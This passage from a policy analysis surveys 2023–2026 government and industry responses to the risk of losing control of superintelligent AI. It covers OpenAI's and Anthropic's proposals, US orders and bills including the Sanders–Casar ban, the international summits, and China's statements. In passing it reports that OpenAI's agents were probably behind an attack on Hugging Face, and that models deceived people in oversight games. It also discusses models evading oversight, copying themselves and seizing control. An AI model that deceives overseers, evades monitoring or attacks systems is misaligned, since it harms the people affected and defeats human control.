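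thezvi agrees that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. The arithmetic supports both of them for short delays. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months, so even a rival at full speed would still be behind at the end of it. It supports the American Enterprise Institute for long ones. A halt of three years would outlast a 12-month lead unless China's pace fell to a third of America's former pace or less.

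A mutual agreement would answer the objection, because both sides would halt. But the measures that protect the American lead could make an agreement harder to reach. China has little reason to accept a freeze that leaves it permanently in second place, and a country that has to smuggle chips will not want to show inspectors where they are. The United States could offer to loosen its export controls in return for inspections, but if the agreement then collapsed, China would have more chips and the American lead would be smaller.

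Even if nobody cheated on an agreement, both countries would give up medicines and other benefits that more advanced AI might have brought. They would also create a powerful inspection system that a government could abuse.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies published proposals for slowing or limiting the most advanced AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

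The proposal would limit how far AI may surpass people, and would raise that limit as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November.

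OpenAI's reason for the rules is that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. Aguirre had made almost the same argument a year earlier. This argument conflicts with most of the industry's safety work, which assumes that alignment would be enough.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the probability *p*_i to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

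exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*_i)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so it is convenient for setting thresholds.

Perplexity is much less convenient for comparing models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small language models beat people at predicting the next token. By that standard, AI passed human level years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. A developer can also make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, by training it to use tools or giving it longer to work on a problem. OpenAI proposes other evaluations alongside perplexity, and a judgment of how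 far ahead of people a system is would have to rest mostly on those.

The proposal doesn't specify a numerical limit or who would enforce it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Depending on how strict it is, the limit could forbid superintelligence altogether or have no effect. OpenAI says it would rather not build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asks other developers to make the same commitment. Its most concrete step so far is deciding to publish its own progress in perplexity.

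Amodei makes more specific proposals in the second part of his essay. He outlines a five-part law for frontier companies: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules on the pace of progress. The risk assessments would cover the start of training and internal use as well as public release, and regulators could block any of the three if the risk were unacceptable.

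The speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models. They could use it for safety work meanwhile, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators could block training or deployment above a threshold if safety had not improved to match, but he does not specify the thresholds.

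Anthropic is itself trying a shorter version of the wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on the next generation's capabilities, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

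| Proposal | What it restricts | Stated limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | How far AI surpasses people, and progress past thresholds without adequate safeguards | None yet | Nobody named |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Government agency |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deployment without matching safety | None yet | Government agency |
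| Anthropic's own waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for research on its successors' capabilities | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

A waiting period has little effect while people do most of the research, because they can keep using older models. Its effect grows as AI takes over the work. If each generation could build the next almost instantly, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26, which might be too many for anyone to examine properly. A company could also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so a regulator would have to measure their combined effect.

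None of these rules would bind a Chinese developer unless China adopted them too. A waiting period would let American companies keep advancing, but more slowly. A fixed limit on capability would stop them once they reached it. A lead of six to 12 months would then disappear in six to 12 months if China continued at America's former pace.

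## What the White House and Congress have said since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic can't make their rivals follow any of these rules, but Congress could, and the president could to some extent. American politicians have talked about losing control of AI since 2023, but most of their binding measures have had other purposes, mainly keeping advanced chips away from China.

Statements from the White House and Congress are hard to classify because speakers seldom say which technology they mean. A senator who wants America to win in AI may be thinking of chip sales, drones or superintelligence. The full leadership claim is only about superintelligence, so an official can sound like Aschenbrenner while describing something closer to a trade policy.

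### The Biden years

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Blumenthal quoted a line Altman had written years earlier, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs, but Altman's post was about machines that could kill everyone.

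Altman asked for an agency that would license models above some level of capability and test whether they could copy themselves and escape. In July the subcommittee heard from Amodei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system in September, but Congress did not enact it.

The White House started in July 2023 with promises from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to follow a set of safeguards. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. Eight more companies joined in September. A White House (2023) fact sheet on the second group also listed the administration's work on cybersecurity and on discrimination by algorithms. Those are reasonable concerns about AI as an ordinary technology, and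 they don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Its definition of models of concern included those that could evade human control through deception. This was a mild form of the control claim, applied to models far short of superintelligence. The order was binding, but it only required companies to report, so a company that told the government its model was deceptive could still release it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

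In 2024 officials gave more attention to US leadership in AI, though they were still concerned about control. In May a bipartisan group of four senators published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for non-military research on AI in general. They also asked committees to work out what AGI is, how likely it is and how dangerous it would be.

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 covered both competition and safety. Its first aim was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, and it ordered federal agencies to adopt the technology faster. It also ordered the government's AI Safety Institute to seek companies' voluntary cooperation in testing at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover whether models could help with weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other dangerous models.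 The last of these is close to the intelligence explosion that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe.

Less than a month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but can't bind it, made the leadership claim outright. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission described AGI as at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and able to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That description goes well beyond most definitions of AGI and fits most definitions of superintelligence. The recommendation covered contracts, funding and priority access to supplies, but not how anyone would control the system once it worked.

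In an interview in January 2025, days before he left office, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. The dangers he listed were mostly the spread of powerful weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. These come from people misusing AI or from its effects on society, rather than from AI escaping human control. He was also troubled that private companies, not the government, were developing such a powerful technology.

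The administration's last big AI measure that month was a binding Commerce Department rule that limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, and of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule was meant to preserve the American lead in AI. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, saying it would burden American companies.

### Trump's return and the race for dominance

Three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance" in order to promote economic competitiveness, national security and human flourishing. The order was about AI in general and required officials to write an action plan within 180 days.

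Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He said people would win the AI future by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He expected AI to make workers more productive and never replace them. This is the ordinary-technology view with a strong preference for American suppliers, and it gives no reason to think that building anything first would let someone dominate the world.

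Vance sounded less certain in May, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled. He accepted for the sake of argument that control might fail, but still assumed that China would control its AI. If Americans can lose control of their AI, China presumably can too.

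The plan appeared on 23 July under the title *Winning the Race*. It argued for leadership in AI on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its recommendations on data centres, exports and permits follow from this claim about market share. The plan also conceded that people poorly understand how frontier systems work inside, and it recommended a government research programme on interpreting and controlling them. It probably included this research because officials could support it without slowing AI development.

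In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a project he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Genesis uses AI and government laboratories to speed up scientific discovery. Unlike the commission's proposal, it does not have acquiring AGI as a stated purpose.

### Two kinds of worry in Congress

On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Clark, of Anthropic, testified. Members of both parties spoke about chips and smuggling, and some also asked about loss of control.

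Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Referring explicitly to AGI and superintelligence, she asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, also warned about uncontrolled AI while supporting limits on what China could buy.

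The two positions are compatible. The formula for weighing control against winning gives some weight to both the chance of control and the chance that the preferred side wins, unless a rival's win would be no worse than one's own. The positions conflict only when a measure raises one chance and lowers the other. Chip controls can give safety researchers more time, so a member who holds both views can easily vote for them. A domestic pause would be harder for that member to support, but the hearing didn't require a vote on one.

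Hawley has put both concerns into bills. In January 2025 he proposed cutting off AI trade and research cooperation with China. On 29 September he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. According to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and would require developers of advanced systems to take part and disclose material such as code and training data.

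According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, "exceed human oversight or operational control", or threaten humanity's existence. It would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

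Either claim could support nationalisation. A government might seize a project to stop it, or to make sure that the government rather than a company held the resulting power, and the bill does not specify which purpose.

Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying with the bill would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says this gives the bill real enforcement power. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, under 2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The minimum would hurt a small developer far more than a leading one, though a court could impose more. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

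### Voluntary access and export controls in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its title puts innovation before security, and its policy section refers to cybersecurity that enhances "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise gave one purpose as keeping the United States the global leader in AI innovation. None of these aims depends on anyone building superintelligence.

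The order does respond to dangerous capabilities, mainly in hacking. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, describes a process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then let the government see those models before release.

Companies could also refuse, because the framework is voluntary and does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages companies to give 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. An agency that needs two weeks to set up its tests would have 16 days left, compared with 76 under the drafts. A month with a model is still better for the government than hearing about it on launch day. But if officials found something alarming,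 they would have to persuade the company to hold the model back or find the power to stop it in some other law.

Three weeks later, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told the Economic Club of New York that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Taken literally, his remark ranks a Chinese lead above any loss of control. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* that two Republicans made similar remarks on 25 June at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said the race was moral as well as economic and military, and that the country could not afford to lose it.

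Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that bit Peter Parker. He said that AI could create superpowers, and that how people used it would decide whether it created a superhero or a supervillain. The comparison depends on the third premise of the leadership claim, because the powers belong to Spider-Man and not to the spider. But Banks and Mast were talking about AI in general at an event on export controls, and nothing in Quaggin's account of their remarks suggests that they had considered superintelligence and judged it controllable.

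Export controls are the clearest case of officials turning their desire for a lead into binding rules. Companies cannot legally ship restricted chips to China without a licence. But the policy is looser than officials have made it sound in speeches. VOA notes that the government has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Those sales would be very hard to justify if officials believed that a few months' lead would settle the future of the world.

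### Trump renames artificial intelligence

In September Trump stated the leadership claim almost word for word when he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports that he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He was therefore making the claim about all AI, including products that people already use. In the UN speech he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

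An executive order followed on 29 September. It directs federal agencies, where the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. According to Eastern Eye, the order's reasoning is that today's frontier systems have gone beyond what people traditionally understood as artificial intelligence. The order also directs officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", so agencies had to start using the term before it had one.

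The new name has already made the public record harder to understand. One article by VOA, the government-funded broadcaster, uses "SI" to mean the AI that helps armies make decisions, which is the subject of an unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Wang's warning about a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. It also reports that Trump opposed rules that would stifle "superintelligence", although he had said "SI". A reader could easily conclude that Trump and Wang were disagreeing about the same technology.

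On the day of the renaming order, Trump also announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The external auditor is an improvement on the promises of 2023, which left outside auditing an open question, but the accord is voluntary, as those promises were. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised it as "tremendous self-regulation", though NDTV Profit reported that nobody could enforce it in court.

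On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its task is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members named were the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

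Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. He was stating the leadership claim, again about AI in general, and didn't specify what to be first at. Superintelligence may offer only one thing to be first at, unlike ordinary technology, where a country can be first in chips and third in robots and the ranking matters moderately. If so, the risk of being first matters as well.

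He has shown some interest in that side of the question. He called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and his task force has 120 days to report on both. According to the Journal, its charter includes a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. Better reporting would be useful, since OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. But the charter covers ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, and none of those clearly allows the government to stop a training run because the model might be uncontrollable.

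Trump himself sounded more cautious on 19 November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. "It's super intelligence, but we have to watch it", he said, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. This is quite different from the control claim, because he spoke as if people would manage the technology and the only question was whether they took care.

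Accounts of Trump's next sentence differ. Korea JoongAng Daily and VOA report that he opposed any form of "globalist" regulation, while Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, gives the word as "robust". The first version would leave room for strict American rules, which the second would seem to exclude. In the excerpts from the pool reports, he announced no new order, bill or rule.

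### The bill to ban superintelligence

By then, some members of Congress had gone much further in the other direction. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

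In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Sanders and Casar based their case on the claim that superintelligence could not be fully controlled. Sanders wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control" in the United States and around the world. They cited the summer's incidents at AI companies, and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology became too dangerous. They said none of the three had taken meaningful steps, which was too strong, because OpenAI had paused some training in August, though only for short periods.

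Sanders also said that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. This argument about who holds power is in some tension with his other one, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, its owners won't decide humanity's future. He can hold both views because he doesn't know which failure would come first, and a ban would prevent both.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The scope of the ban depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the sponsors have given more than one definition. Sanders and Casar give the widest in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes a narrower one in the bill as introduced. Casar gave a third in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

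| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence | Covers a system that only equals people? | Covers one that surpasses people but obeys them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Yes | Yes |
| Introduced bill, as The Standard describes it | Surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Only if it is that dangerous | Yes |
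| Casar's interview | Goes beyond people's ability to control it or turn it off | Only if people can't control it | No |

A ban that used the summary's definition would cover AGI, and perhaps some products already on sale, since some researchers say AGI has arrived. Casar's definition is narrow and nearly makes the case for a ban true by definition, because hardly anyone wants a machine that no one can turn off. But nobody can test for it in advance, so a regulator would have to predict whether people could control a system before the developer built it, and experts disagree about that. A ban that defined superintelligence by capability would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover a superintelligence that people could control, if such a thing is possible.

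The introduced bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive when told to, as they did in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran. Unless the final rules set a high threshold for deception, this provision could ban much of today's AI.

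The pause is easier to apply because it depends on computing power. Under the House bill, an advanced system is generally one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the bill's threshold in about 29 days, and a cluster of 100,000 in about three. So the pause would affect many more developers than the handful at the frontier. Casar said the pause would not stop all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical uses.

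The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. A law of this kind needs such updates because better algorithms make any fixed limit on computing power less effective.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety fault, so the bill would need an exception for such work if it does not already have one. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place. If a president who opposed the law refused to staff the department, the pause would last longer.

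Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. These penalties are far heavier than the fines in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and they fit the belief behind the ban. A fine makes sense when the damage is repairable, but neither prison nor a fine would help much after a permanent loss of control, so the law has to deter people beforehand.

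The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Banks and Mast want export controls to keep the United States ahead of China, but the bill would use them to pursue a ban that applies to everyone. Casar compares this approach with Cold War arms control.

Casar had a weaker answer for people in the industry and elsewhere who oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address what China would do while American companies waited. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the same objection, that a purely American ban might only help competitors overseas. Ro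 Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, addressed that objection more directly by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", without making an American ban the first step.

Daniel Castro of ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called the ban a "profound mistake" that would deny Americans medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower prices. He assumes that more capable AI brings more benefits, which is a better argument against banning the next few models than against banning a machine that could overpower everyone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something "more measured".

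Some people inside the companies went further than he did. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The same report said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said even a failed attempt showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy.

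### After the November elections

Republicans lost that control in the midterm elections of 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wrote on X that a pause, regulation of "this out of control industry" and a ban on superintelligence should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". In another post, sharing Wang's essay, she wrote that action "can't wait until 2027". The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so acting sooner would have needed votes from the outgoing Republican majority.

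On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, so the speech changed no law. No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September.

Earlier in the year Sanders had concentrated on the economy. The findings in his bill for a moratorium on new data centres, published on his Senate office's website, cite Jeff Bezos's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots and Bill Gates's prediction that people won't be needed "for most things". The December speech still dealt with jobs, privacy and children, but he now put the survival of the species above them. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him as saying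 that if AI became smarter than people there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control". He clearly meant superintelligence. He added that most scientists believed it could happen very soon, though surveys of AI researchers show much wider disagreement.

In Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders says that AI may turn out well without safeguards but that he would "be rather safe than sorry". This is a good reason to guard against a small chance of disaster when the precautions have few downsides. People who fear a Chinese victory will answer that a pause is also risky, and that they would rather guard against that risk. So the argument persuades people who already think a rival's win is the lesser danger, or who expect China to pause too.

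Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. The Democratic majority will decide which bills come to a vote and which chief executives have to testify. Gioino expects Sanders to chair the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, where he could hold hearings on AI and work. But the proposed ban went to other committees, whose chairs may be less keen on it.

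Passing it would be much harder. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so at least some Republicans would have to support it. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Sponsors could instead attach a weaker measure to a spending or defence bill that Trump wanted to sign. For example, the measure could require companies to give government testers the 30 days of early access he has asked for. Members who mainly want to beat China could support that without agreeing to a pause.

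Clayton's report should arrive early in the new Congress. If the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force, they end on 1 February 2027. Republicans would find it harder to dismiss a recommendation for binding rules from the president's own intelligence chief than one from Sanders, but Trump set up the task force to keep America in the lead.

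## What China, Europe and international meetings have said since 2023

A worldwide ban like the one Sanders wants would need the consent of China, the European Union, Britain and most other governments with an AI industry. Since 2023, several of them have talked about losing control of AI, but few were referring to superintelligence. Their agreements are mostly voluntary.

### The British warning and the summits that followed

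In a speech on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could completely lose control of the kind of AI sometimes called superintelligence. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Instead, he set up an institute to test models and invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park the following week.

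Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one possible source of risk. The declaration doesn't estimate how likely such problems are or require anyone to stop development if they appear.

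Ministers were more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They recognised severe risks from systems that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China did not sign their statement. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

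Control of advanced AI had almost disappeared as a subject by the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries signed a statement that called for safe and trustworthy AI in general terms but dealt more with jobs, energy and access. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text offered too little on global governance and the harder questions of national security, so it was still interested in the risks.

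At New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

| Final text | On control | On competition | Which of the US, China and Britain joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Problems of control and catastrophic harm | No mention of a race; asks for "pro-innovation" rules | All three |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Deception, self-copying, evading oversight | Innovation as a goal beside safety | US and Britain |
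| Paris, 2025 | Safe and trustworthy AI, in general terms | Avoiding concentrated markets | China |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI, in general terms | Wider access to AI resources | All three |

None of these texts contains the claim that a particular country must lead. This is weak evidence of what the signatories believed, because no government would sign a statement that another country had to win. The passages on competition are about companies with too much of the market or poor countries with too little computing power.

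The change is partly due to the hosts' different priorities. Britain planned its summit around the most advanced models, France wanted investment, and India wanted access to AI for developing countries. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, still discussed loss of control at length in its 2026 edition, so governments in New Delhi had that warning available when they chose to write about other topics.

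### Britain and the European Union after Bletchley

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The new name sounded closer to Washington's position, but the institute kept working on control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with foreign partners, and its researchers later warned that automated alignment research could give false assurance.

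British law has changed less. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee based its case on severe risks to human rights, which don't depend on superintelligence. Other parliamentarians worry about superintelligence itself. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

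Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated in her annual address in September 2023 a statement by AI researchers and company heads that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. At the Paris summit she instead said that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was "still up for grabs", and she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for investment.

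In May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. She used the new forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget, though it might have alarmed a leader who took seriously the claim that superintelligence could not be controlled.

EU law is stricter than these speeches suggest. The AI Act of 2024 makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the House bill to pause advanced AI. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers should always examine, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers can decline to sign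 the code, but they must still comply with the act.

The EU has since postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, largely to help European companies compete, but those rules are separate from the duties on powerful models. The EU has gone further than the US federal government in making developers address loss of control. Developers can still build a superintelligence, though, if they manage its risks well enough to satisfy a regulator.

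### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council held its first session on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the creators of AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. He also asked for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal weapons that work without human control.

Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the council that AI could lead to human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said rules should stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". But he also said that whether AI was good or evil depended on how people used and regulated it, which describes AI as a tool that people will continue to control.

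The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 and, the Associated Press reported, warned it about the risks of AI. The council is unlikely to settle the matter, because the United States and China can each veto any resolution that would bind them.

### What China's leaders say about control

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, eight days before Sunak's speech. It says that AI must always remain under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI, objections plainly aimed at American export controls. Chinese officials have repeated both demands since.

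In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted early-warning and emergency systems to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". He also called for self-reliance in chips and software and a focus on applications. Three months later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. He also raised the question of who benefits from AI, warning that it could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

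The fullest official Chinese treatment of loss of control is in a safety framework by a national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency centre. The first version, from 2024, said nobody could rule out that AI would gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles and mentioned threats to human survival. These warnings are close to Bostrom's and Russell's arguments, and more explicit than those in most American policy documents. But the framework is guidance and doesn't forbid anyone to build such a system.

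Xi raised the subject again in both his meetings with Trump in the autumn of 2026. According to the official account reproduced in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈（新华社）* (2026), he told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He wanted them to prevent people from misusing AI and to keep it under human *guankong*, a word that covers both management and control. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as saying that both countries have the ability and responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control".

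He repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with a reference to security risks, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

China's leaders thus talk about human control more regularly than Trump does, but that doesn't show that they accept the control claim. A one-party state has its own reasons to want technology under control, and an official worried about chatbots criticising the party can use the same phrase as one worried about extinction. Xi also hasn't said publicly what China would give up to keep AI under control.

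### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

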